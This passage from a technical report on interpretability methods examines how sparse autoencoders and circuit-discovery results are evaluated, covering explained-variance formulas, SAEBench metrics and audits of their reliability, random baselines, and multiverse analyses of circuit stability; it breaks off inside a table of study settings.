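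The next experiment used 50 concepts with a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true concepts and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAE explained more than twice as much variance as the correct SAE, though its latents barely resembled the concepts. A researcher comparing the two on a plot of explained variance against L0 would therefore reject the correct SAE. Setting L0 too low affected every latent, while setting it too high also mixed concepts but left many latents correct.

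The measure proposed for real models is how strongly latents that should be inactive line up with typical activations. Clean latents should hardly line up at all, so the best L0 is where this measure is lowest. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B, it was lowest at the L0 where small numbers of latents best detected known concepts.

They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Their experiments on artificial data are convincing about the mechanism, but the claim about existing SAEs assumes that language models store concepts as sums of separate directions, which nobody can check directly. Still, the work is a good reason not to accept a default k of 100 for every layer and model. Orchestra Research's target of 50 to 200 would be too broad to help much, since the best value could be anywhere inside or outside that range.

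### Three formulas for explained variance

Researchers usually define explained variance as one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who posts as StefanHex, drew attention in early 2025 to three ways of computing it. Let xₙ be the activation for token n, x̂ₙ its reconstruction, μ the average activation and N the number of tokens. The first formula is

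FVU_A = [ (1/N) Σₙ ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² ] / [ (1/N) Σₙ ‖xₙ − μ‖² ]

The numerator is the average squared error and the denominator is the variance of the data. The second formula divides for each token and then averages:

FVU_B = (1/N) Σₙ ( ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / ‖xₙ − μ‖² )

These are the ratio of sums and the mean of ratios from the start of this report. At the time, SAELens used FVU_B, and so did SAEBench, a suite of eight SAE evaluations by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025).

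The third version computes a separate FVU for each of the d coordinates and averages those:

FVU_C = (1/d) Σⱼ [ Σₙ (xₙⱼ − x̂ₙⱼ)² / Σₙ (xₙⱼ − μⱼ)² ]

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with variances of 99 and 1. An SAE that reconstructs the first perfectly and always predicts the average for the second has an FVU_A of 1% and an FVU_C of 50%. Rotating the coordinate system changes FVU_C but not the other two metrics, because FVU_C treats each coordinate separately. FVU_C played no part in the dispute that followed.

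A separate and simpler error is to leave out μ, so that the denominator measures distance from zero and not from the average. This makes the denominator too large and the score too good. For the first formula, the effect follows from the γ that predicts dead latents:

FVU without μ = FVU_A / (1 + γ²)

If γ is 0.3, a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 20% becomes 18.3%, which is hardly noticeable. If γ is 1, it becomes 10%, so explained variance rises from 80% to 90%. Marks found this error in Bloom's code in 2024. Bloom corrected it, recomputed the scores for the same layers and got very similar results. The different text lengths were probably a larger cause of their disagreement about explained variance.

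### The K-means comparison

The difference between the first two formulas mattered in an argument about what SAEs prove. An SAE can compress a 512-coordinate activation into about 100 active latents and keep most of the variance. Heimersheim at first took this as fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of a few concepts. But the activations may just form clusters, in which case any method that finds them will score well.

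To test this, Heimersheim compared SAEs with K-means, a standard clustering method that replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed number of centers. This makes it comparable to an SAE with an L0 of 1. Heimersheim ran K-means on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 4,096 or 16,384 clusters to match the number of latents in the SAEs. The SAE scores were taken directly from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and their evaluation results. Both sets of scores were based on 128-token texts from OpenWebText. Heimersheim hoped this made them comparable but warned that there might be some mismatch.

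In the first version of the post, clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. If this result had held up, it would have been awkward for SAE research, because one cluster center per token would have explained as much variance as a hundred active latents.

Josh Engels tried to reproduce the result and got only 60%, or 72% with Heimersheim's own formula. Engels also doubted the result itself, because the cluster centers are a possible solution for an SAE that uses one latent at a time, so SAEs with more latents should do at least as well. He noticed that the code hadn't subtracted the average. Heimersheim fixed this, which changed the numbers by only 3% to 8%, too little to explain the result.

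The larger problem was that the clustering scores used FVU_A, while the SAE scores from Neuronpedia used FVU_B. Engels and Adam Karvonen, who led the work on SAEBench, had suggested running the clusters through SAEBench's code as if they were an SAE, which would apply the same formula to both. After the correction, K-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance, comparable to the simplest SAEs but less than the better ones, which often explain more than 90%.

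The top clustering score had fallen by only three points. The conclusion probably changed mainly because FVU_B had put the SAEs at a disadvantage by giving them lower scores than FVU_A would have.

Engels also ran the comparison on GPT-2 with 3,072 clusters. Clustering explained about 87% of the variance and an SAE with 32 active latents about 95%, which is consistent with the correction. Heimersheim now considered the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs. A quick test on random data had explained 70% to 85% of the variance, which would suggest that high explained variance is easy to get without any concepts, but Heimersheim hadn't checked that code and told readers not to trust it.

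Other doubts about the comparison remained. One commenter asked whether K-means had made several passes over its data while the SAEs had made only one. Engels suspected clustering does unusually well on small models, where many latents just correspond to single words. Heimersheim thought the SAEs for Pythia-70M might be weak.

### Where the code divided

For each token, the evaluation code summed the squared error over the activation's coordinates, did the same for the squared distance from the average, and divided the first sum by the second. It stored these ratios in a list, and a later line joined the lists from all the batches and took the mean. The per-token division was easy to miss, even for someone reading the source.

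One experienced reader looked at the first part, saw two separate sums and a division, and concluded that the library was using FVU_A. StefanHex replied that those sums run over the coordinates of a vector, not over tokens, and pointed to the later line:

`metrics[f"{metric_name}"] = torch.cat(metric_values).mean().item()`

That line handles several metrics and doesn't mention variance. Averaging at the end is harmless for most of them, such as the mean squared error, but it matters for explained variance because the division is done before the averaging.

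Heimersheim's revised code computes both versions of FVU and saves them in separate columns, `FVU_conventional` and `FVU_saebench`. The two lines of code differ only in where they call `mean`.

### Bug or alternative definition

The same reader would have been very surprised if FVU_B were a real alternative and not a bug. FVU_B isn't a fraction of the variance, and its denominator can be close to zero for a token near the average. Heimersheim also thought FVU_A was more sensible because it matches the usual statistical definition. Heimersheim and Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, couldn't think of a natural quantity that FVU_B measures. But Heimersheim had the impression that people regarded the two as alternative definitions and that a researcher just had to pick one.

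FVU_B has more merit than the discussion suggested. The start token often has a much larger norm than other tokens, and squaring widens the gap. In the invented example from the section on TransformerLens, the start token has a norm of 3,000 and every other token has a norm of 100. In a text of 128 tokens with those norms, the start token contributes about 9 million to the sum of squares and the other 127 together contribute 1.27 million. An SAE that reconstructed only the start token would explain about 88% of the variance by FVU_A and less than 1% by FVU_B. In that case FVU_B is closer to what most people would want to know, although excluding the start token would be a better fix.

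FVU_B is a reasonable measure of how well an SAE does on a typical token. The bug was calling it explained variance, because a reader who knows the statistical term will assume it means FVU_A.

The practical damage was probably limited. When Heimersheim computed both formulas for a range of SAEs, the results were roughly proportional within each layer, although the ratio differed between layers 3 and 4. If FVU_B is 1.3 times FVU_A in some layer, two SAEs with an FVU_A of 8% and 16% have an FVU_B of 10.4% and 20.8%, so their order is the same. Papers that compared SAEs from one layer with a single formula would mostly have ranked them correctly.

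The choice of formula matters more for fixed targets. The first of those SAEs explains 92% of the variance by one formula and 89.6% by the other, so it passes Orchestra Research's 90% target only if the library divides after averaging. Comparisons between layers are also less reliable, because the ratio changes from layer to layer. The proportionality was observed in only two layers of one small model, and it could fail for a method that does unusually well on tokens near the average, as a new type of SAE might.

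A crosscoder is a newer relative of the SAE that reconstructs activations from several layers at once. One researcher asked in the discussion whether to join the layers into a single long vector before computing the score. The answer was no, because layers can have very different norms and the largest would dominate. The advice was to compute a score for each layer and average the scores only if they are similar.

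### What the libraries compute now

Heimersheim contacted the SAEBench developers about offering both formulas and expected to do the same for SAELens. The training code in SAELens version 6 logs `explained_variance`, which divides after averaging, and `explained_variance_legacy`, which keeps the old calculation. SAELens dashboards from before and after the change can therefore show different quantities under the same name.

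| Library | Explained variance in the training log | Dead latent |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens 6 | One minus FVU_A, with the FVU_B version as "legacy" | No firing in 1,000 steps by default |
| dictionary_learning | Like FVU_A, but ignores constant errors | No firing in 10 million tokens (TopK trainer) |
| sparsify | Logs FVU_A itself | No firing in 10 million tokens by default |

The dictionary_learning library calculates explained variance from the variance of the errors, so it subtracts the average error first. If an SAE's reconstruction were wrong by the same vector on every token, dictionary_learning would report 100% explained variance, while the other two libraries would report less. This should rarely matter, because a trained SAE can correct constant error with its bias and so should have little of it. It could matter when someone uses an SAE on activations from a differently processed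 model, where the average may have shifted.

All three also compute the training score one batch at a time. Averaging these scores introduces a mean of ratios across batches, but the effect is small because the variance is nearly the same between batches of thousands of tokens.

A paper can avoid most of this ambiguity by giving a one-line formula for its metric. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post on SAEs that reconstruct activations well, defines its score as one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance from the mean. Anyone can recompute that score without knowing which library produced it.

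## SAEBench and the audit of its settings, 2025 to 2026

Explained variance and loss recovered measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations, but researchers mostly want latents that match concepts, and nobody has a list of a language model's concepts to check them against. By the end of 2024, researchers had proposed at least nine improved kinds of SAE, but most of this work only measured whether reconstruction was better at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme example of why that isn't enough. An SAE with unlimited latents could reserve one for every possible activation. It would reconstruct them perfectly with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing.

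They built SAEBench to test SAEs in other ways. They released a beta in December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025, along with more than 200 SAEs trained for comparison. It has eight evaluations:

| Evaluation | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Swaps in the SAE's reconstructions and measures how well the model still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a latent from example texts, then predict which new texts activate it |
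| Sparse probing | Finds the one to five latents most related to a labeled concept, such as French text, and trains a classifier on them alone |
| Feature absorption | Looks for gaps in a latent, such as a "starts with S" latent that stays off for "short" because another latent covers that word |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents to make the model worse at questions on dangerous biology but not on other subjects |
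| RAVEL | Edits latents to change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Removes latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Removes latents to damage the recognition of one category but not of others |

The main finding was that, at the usual values of L0, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight evaluations (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), although they reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs have nested dictionaries. Training forces a small part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations alone, then a larger part that contains it, and so on. Karvonen and colleagues concluded from the results that better reconstruction does not reliably mean better performance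 in practice. The Matryoshka advantage was clearest for the largest dictionaries, and on SCR it did not appear in Pythia-160M, the smaller of their two language models.

Karvonen and colleagues also reversed an early result. In the beta release, they reported that standard ReLU SAEs showed less feature absorption than newer types, but after they improved the training, ReLU SAEs showed the most. They attributed the original result to a high share of dead latents, so a flaw in an SAE could improve at least one of its scores.

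### How standard settings become targets

Neuronpedia hosts a public browser for the results, which works much like a leaderboard. Anyone with a new SAE can run the same code and see where it ranks. The comparison is fair only if the settings are also the same, so researchers have a strong reason not to change them. For example, automated interpretability samples 1,000 latents and uses texts of 128 tokens, and SCR trains its classifiers on batches of 16 examples. The developers chose these values for practical reasons, but anyone who tunes an SAE to rank higher is also tuning it to these values.

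Later researchers may also take a score as the definition of interpretability. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the term specifically for what automated metrics like SAEBench's measure.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this. They did not combine the eight scores into one, because any weighting would be arbitrary, and they advised testing each new method at several values of L0. They also required every metric to be deterministic. A fixed random seed makes a score repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the score would change with another seed.

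### How SCR and TPP work

SCR and TPP both remove latents and watch what happens to simple classifiers. For SCR, the software takes short biographies and goes through these steps:

1. Keep only the male professors and the female nurses.
2. Train a classifier to tell professors from nurses. It can rely on gender or profession, because the two always go together in these texts.
3. Train a separate classifier to recognize gender, and use it to rank the SAE's latents by how much they contribute to gender.
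4. Set the top N of these latents to zero.
5. Test the profession classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that removing the latents achieved:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

Suppose the biased classifier gets 65% on the balanced set and an unbiased one gets 95%. If removing the gender latents raises the biased classifier to 74%, the score is 9/30, or 0.3.

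For TPP, which does not require a misleading clue in the data, the software trains a yes-or-no classifier for each of several professions. It then removes the N latents that contribute most to one classifier, such as the one for dentists, and measures how much accuracy each classifier loses. The score is the dentist classifier's loss minus the average loss of the others, so losses of 20 points and 3 points give a score of 0.17. The formula printed in the SAEBench paper subtracts in the opposite direction, which would make a good SAE's score negative, but the published scores are positive.

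Both scores depend heavily on N. If N is too small, much of the concept survives in other latents and the score stays near zero. If it is too large, the software also removes latents for other concepts. SAEBench reports results for several values up to 500. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 for their main results because a person could reasonably inspect 20 latents by hand. They found that comparisons between types of SAE were consistent from 5 to 50 but not at 500.

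SAEs trained on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing, had already scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues warned against reading this as a flaw in the metric, since classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy, which makes the scores incomparable.

### Five runs on one SAE

Fourteen months after version 1.0, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited five of the eight evaluations, along with sae-probes, a larger version of sparse probing added to the suite after that release. The simplest test was to evaluate one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE, from Google's Gemma Scope collection, has about 65,000 latents. Because the SAE did not change between runs, any spread in its scores is reseed noise.

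| Score | Standard deviation | Mean | Noise (deviation / mean) | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, top-500 | 0.022 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

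The last column answers a practical question: if two SAEs have one run each, how far apart must their scores be before the gap means anything? The difference between two noisy scores has √2 times the standard deviation of one, s. With s estimated from only five runs, a 95% test multiplies this by 2.78, so the threshold is

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For TPP at top-50, the threshold is nearly as large as the score itself. Running several seeds per SAE and averaging them helps. By the audit's formula, the multiplier falls from 3.93 to about 2.3 with three seeds and 1.5 with five. (The text of the audit gives 1.6 and 1.0, which are too low.)

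The contrast between 0.2% and 23% somewhat exaggerates the difference in noise, because the percentages are relative to the mean score and TPP's mean is small. In absolute terms, TPP at top-50 is about ten times as noisy as sae-probes, although the percentages differ by a factor of about a hundred. Noise also matters mainly when scores are close. Karvonen and colleagues reported margins of 30% to 40% between types of SAE on SCR, well above the noise at their setting of 20 latents.

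A stable overall score can also hide variation in its components. RAVEL's overall score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. Across the five runs, these two components had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their average was only 0.001. It would have been about 0.013 if the two had varied independently. The components must therefore move in opposite directions, so some seeds give stronger edits with more side effects.

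Chanin repeated the test on three more SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1, and found a similar pattern. All these runs together took about 40 hours on one graphics card and $30 in fees for the language model that judges the latents, so developers could reseed routinely.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next followed two sets of SAEs through training. One set had two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated at up to 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score all improved steadily.

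TPP and SCR did not consistently rise during training. TPP fell for all four SAEs at top-50 and above, although it rose at top-10. At top-10, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 and 0.05 over the whole run. Both drops are larger than the 0.031 that noise could explain. Someone using SCR to decide when to stop training could conclude that they should have stopped near the beginning.

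Karvonen and colleagues had checked the same thing in the beta release and found that scores rose on average throughout training. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies tracked different types of SAE and the later paper's runs stopped at 500 million tokens.

A falling SCR score is evidence of a fault in the metric only if the SAE is getting better. Chanin's earlier work with Garriga-Alonso gives a reason to doubt that it is, since an SAE with too low an L0 can reduce its error by learning blended latents. The decline alone therefore doesn't show whether SCR or the training was at fault.

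The other set tested finer distinctions, like those researchers make when they tune an SAE. It had four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three random seeds. Only seven of the 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than noise: four core measures, mostly of reconstruction, along with sae-probes at one and five latents and RAVEL's overall score. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP at top-10, each training seed produced a different winner. Picking winners at random would do this 38% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. As Chanin notes, the result only illustrates the problem. The variants may also have been about equally good, in which case no score should have separated them.

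### SAEs with known features

For a more direct test, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality was known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) had built artificial activations for this purpose in *SynthSAEBench*, arguing that benchmarks based on language models were too noisy to tell improved SAEs apart. Each activation is a weighted sum of a few of 16,384 known directions, or features, some of which occur together or form hierarchies. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five types at seven levels of L0. Each had 4,096 latents, so it could be expected to learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

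The ground-truth measure pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages how closely their directions match. The table shows the correlation between the ranking of the 35 SAEs by each score and their ranking by this measure, where +1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16), for combinations of features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
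| TPP (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Changing only N turns SCR from a fair measure of SAE quality into one that mostly gives worse SAEs higher scores. TPP shows the opposite pattern and was useless at top-10. It also tracked quality better when the test used rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn, with correlations of +0.42 to +0.75. A good test should show no correlation with quality on those features, so TPP is probably measuring something other than how well the SAE learned its features.

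Chanin also made a perfect SAE by copying the true features into it. At the top-10 setting, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The reversal may occur because SCR removes a fixed number of latents, N. In the perfect SAE, the misleading concept takes up one latent, or two if it combines two features. SCR still removes ten, so at least eight of them carry other information that the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the concept across ten latents loses less of that information. This would also explain why the correlation gets worse as N grows, though the audit documents the reversal without identifying its cause.

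Even the batch size of the classifiers, which a paper about SAEs is unlikely to report, affects how well SCR correlates with truth. In one check that also included the perfect SAE and some deliberately broken ones, the correlation was +0.79 at the default batch size of 16 and +0.54 at 64.

Chanin recommends dropping both SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong. The case against SCR depends more on the setting, because its correlation of +0.65 at top-10 is about as good as sparse probing's for single features. The top-500 result is also less surprising given the earlier warning about that value. But the correlation was already −0.31 at top-50, a setting Karvonen and colleagues had considered safe. On three altered versions of the artificial data, SCR's correlation at top-10 ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though each figure comes from only five trained SAEs.

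### Why sae-probes did better

The sae-probes evaluation comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether SAEs improve on existing methods in a practical classification task. According to Chanin's summary, SAE-based classifiers did worse than ordinary ones. The test nevertheless turned out to be the most reliable way to compare SAEs with each other.

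Chanin credits two design choices for the steadier results of sae-probes. It uses 113 datasets, while the original sparse probing uses five, so an unlucky sample in one dataset has less effect on the average. It also chooses the strength of the penalty on each classifier's weights by testing several values on held-out data, which the original doesn't do. The audit didn't test the two changes separately. The standard deviation falls from 0.009 to 0.001 with one latent, but only from 0.003 to 0.002 with five.

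SCR and TPP, the two metrics that Chanin recommends dropping, can detect a fault that the most reliable metric can't. An SAE's encoder determines which latents are on, and its decoder stores the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. Chanin shuffled the decoder, giving every latent another latent's direction. This ruins the SAE, but the scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability stayed the same because all three use only the encoder. SCR fell from 0.21 to zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004 and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29. Dropping SCR and TPP would leave RAVEL and the reconstruction scores to check the decoder.

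The audit has other gaps. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL on artificial data because both need real language. Absorption and unlearning were left out altogether. The training runs all used one layer of one language model, Gemma-2-2B. Activations in the artificial data are sums of separate directions, which may not be true of real models. Chanin co-wrote both SAEBench and the artificial benchmark. This makes the criticism of SAEBench more credible, but someone else still needs to check the artificial benchmark used as the standard of truth.

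### Random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well an SAE would score if part of it never learned anything. They trained SAEs with the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. In a third version, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B:

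| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found real features.

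The claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. It relies on taking the best baseline separately for each score, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines and the fully trained SAEs perform equally well.

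The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that starting point. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder can still learn a lot under this constraint.

Chanin's shuffled decoder shows that freezing the decoder is the wrong control for probing and interpretability scores, which depend only on the encoder. The fair control is an SAE with a frozen encoder, and the gap between it and the fully trained SAE is wider. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The frozen-encoder SAE's sparse probing score of 0.64 is still uncomfortably high (guessing gets 0.5), because some of its tens of thousands of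 random latents will line up with a concept by chance.

The most worrying result, reported in an appendix, is that a baseline that failed completely in Llama-3-8B still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The baseline had an explained variance of zero, and its probing results were no better than guessing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail at every intended change but cause no side effects. RAVEL can hardly distinguish a good SAE from a broken one at that layer, though it can at the Gemma-2-2B layer in the table.

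Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE also train the three baselines and report the gap for each metric, so that readers can compare a score such as 0.72 with what the baselines achieve. Their experiments on artificial data are harder to dismiss than the baseline results. Three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance in that data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

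### Interpretability and steering

People also use SAEs to steer a language model by adding a latent's direction to the residual stream as the model generates text. Adding the direction of a latent that stands for cake, for example, should make the model mention cake. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores steer models better. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored their interpretability with SAEBench. They measured steering with the AxBench benchmark, in which a language model judges whether the output contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

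The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means the SAE with the higher interpretability score is also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and disappeared in the densest. When Wang and colleagues steered only with latents that had a large effect on the model's next word, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The intervals for 0.298 and 0.08 overlap, so it is less certain that the correlation fell than that it was weak.

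The shuffled decoder suggests one reason for the weak link. SAEBench's interpretability score depends only on the encoder, while steering uses the decoder's direction. An SAE can therefore have latents that are easy to describe but steer the model in an unhelpful direction. Wang and colleagues still think the descriptions are useful, but not for choosing an SAE for steering.

### What a shared benchmark made possible

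All three of these studies used SAEBench's code or methods. In 2024, Marks and Bloom had needed outside help to explain why their two codebases disagreed. Chanin could instead start by checking nine scores for a public SAE against results the SAEBench developers had posted. Eight agreed to within 0.012, and SCR at top-500 differed by 0.042, which is within its noise. Critics could then argue about the metrics without first having to rule out a mistake in their own copy of the code. One evaluation, RAVEL, needed a repair because its code crashed with a newer version of the Hugging Face library it depends on.

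A bad setting in a shared benchmark affects everyone who uses it. Many papers can agree on a ranking for the same wrong reason, whereas their mistakes would at least differ if each group had its own version of SCR. But a shared version is also easier to correct, and one audit covers every paper that used it.

Correcting the code doesn't correct the conclusions people have already drawn from it. SCR and TPP were two of the five evaluations that Matryoshka SAEs won in 2025. Matryoshka SAEs still win on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, so the claim that reconstruction is a poor guide to other qualities probably still holds. But the audit didn't cover absorption, and in its test of similar SAEs, a different SAE won on sparse probing with one latent for each training seed.

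## Varying all the settings of circuit discovery at once, 2025 to 2026

Chanin's audit mostly changed one SAEBench setting at a time, as did most tests of circuit scores. Such tests can show that a setting matters, but not how often two competent researchers would reach different conclusions if each made every choice independently. Two recent studies come closer to measuring this because they varied many settings together. Both examined circuit discovery, in which software searches a model for the connections behind a behavior.

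### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis repeats a study under every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. Three psychologists and a statistician proposed it in 2016 and demonstrated it on two published studies of whether women's religiosity changes over the menstrual cycle. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious on fertile days, while women in relationships were more religious. The researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, whom to exclude, and whether a woman dating one person counted as single.

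The original paper reported one version of each study's data, but related papers had often made these choices differently. Combining the alternatives gave 120 versions of the first study's data, and the effect was statistically significant in only 7. In the second study, it was significant in 88 of 210 versions, and the result depended heavily on how the researchers classified the women who were dating.

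Specification curve analysis is closely related to multiverse analysis. A specification is one complete combination of choices, and the curve plots the results of all specifications in order of size, with marks underneath showing the choices behind each result. FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis* lists the use of inferential statistics as another difference from multiverse analysis.

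Short et al. (2026), in a guide for several disciplines, observe that researchers can often defend such choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, worry that a choice may look arbitrary when it is not. They therefore distinguish between options that are equivalent in principle, options that are not, and cases where nobody knows. If a multiverse includes a bad option or one that answers a different question, its results will vary more, but the extra variation does not show how fragile the original finding was.

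### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample, much like the result of an opinion poll. They used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of corrupting each connection (edge) without a separate run of the model for each one:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the score

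The basic version takes the gradient at a single input. Two variants average the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted inputs, as integrated gradients does, and another averages the gradients at only those two inputs. The software averages each edge's estimates over many prompts and builds a circuit from the edges estimated to matter most. Méloux and colleagues kept their library's defaults for the settings they weren't testing.

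They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 10 edges that share 5 have an overlap of 5/15, or 33%.

To see how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts, researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and reran the search on each. Across three language models and three tasks, the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The average overlap was 79% with freshly generated datasets and 80% with paraphrased prompts.

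This gap is odd because two resampled datasets should differ from each other about as much as two fresh ones of the same size. The circuits for Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification (IOI) also disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling experiment, but on 15% in the experiment with fresh datasets. Something besides the resampling probably differed between the two experiments, perhaps the number of prompts, so the 56% may exaggerate the problem.

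The averages also hide large differences between tasks. For GPT-2 small, the overlap under resampling was 67% on IOI and 100% on subject-verb agreement. The 100% is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the settings tried on that task gave a circuit with just one edge.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, the same gradient method produced two very different circuits for the task of completing a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt. The runs differed in the replacement value and in whether the software summed the scores over prompts or took their median. One circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, and they shared only 3, an overlap of 8.6%. The overlap could not have exceeded 36% even if the larger circuit had contained the whole smaller one, but sharing 3 edges out of 10 is still poor. Each circuit disagreed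 with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly the faulty one.

The 7.1% overlap on IOI is less informative because the two circuits shared one edge and both disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small. The 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, so most edges were left out of every circuit. The circuits overlapped much less in the edges they included, since about half of those 464 appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits.

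Part of the trouble is that an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was often about half the mean when the effects were computed exactly, and often larger than the mean when they were estimated with edge attribution patching. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. But the software has to keep or drop each edge, and an error of that size can move an edge across the cutoff.

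Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 80%. To reach that overlap, two circuits of equal size would need to share about 89% of their edges. Only the one-edge circuit met this threshold. They also warn that instability doesn't prove that a model has no single correct circuit, because more data or a better approximation could reduce the instability. If a circuit were unidentifiable in principle, even unlimited data wouldn't identify it.

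### A study of circuits as legal evidence

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked what this instability would mean for someone who had to rely on a circuit. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including the system's "general logic". The passages Mahale quotes don't require circuits, but a provider might offer one as evidence. The circuit would be weak evidence if a second analyst with the same model and software would have filed a contradictory statement.

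The need is less urgent now that an amendment has moved the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, ten days before the date on Mahale's paper, to December 2, 2027. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, says these systems include AI used in hiring and credit assessment. For systems embedded in products, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

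Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the IOI task with AutoCircuit, the library that Miller and colleagues released. The study was preregistered, which means that Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. Every option came from a published implementation:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective, used to rank the edges | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 |
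| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

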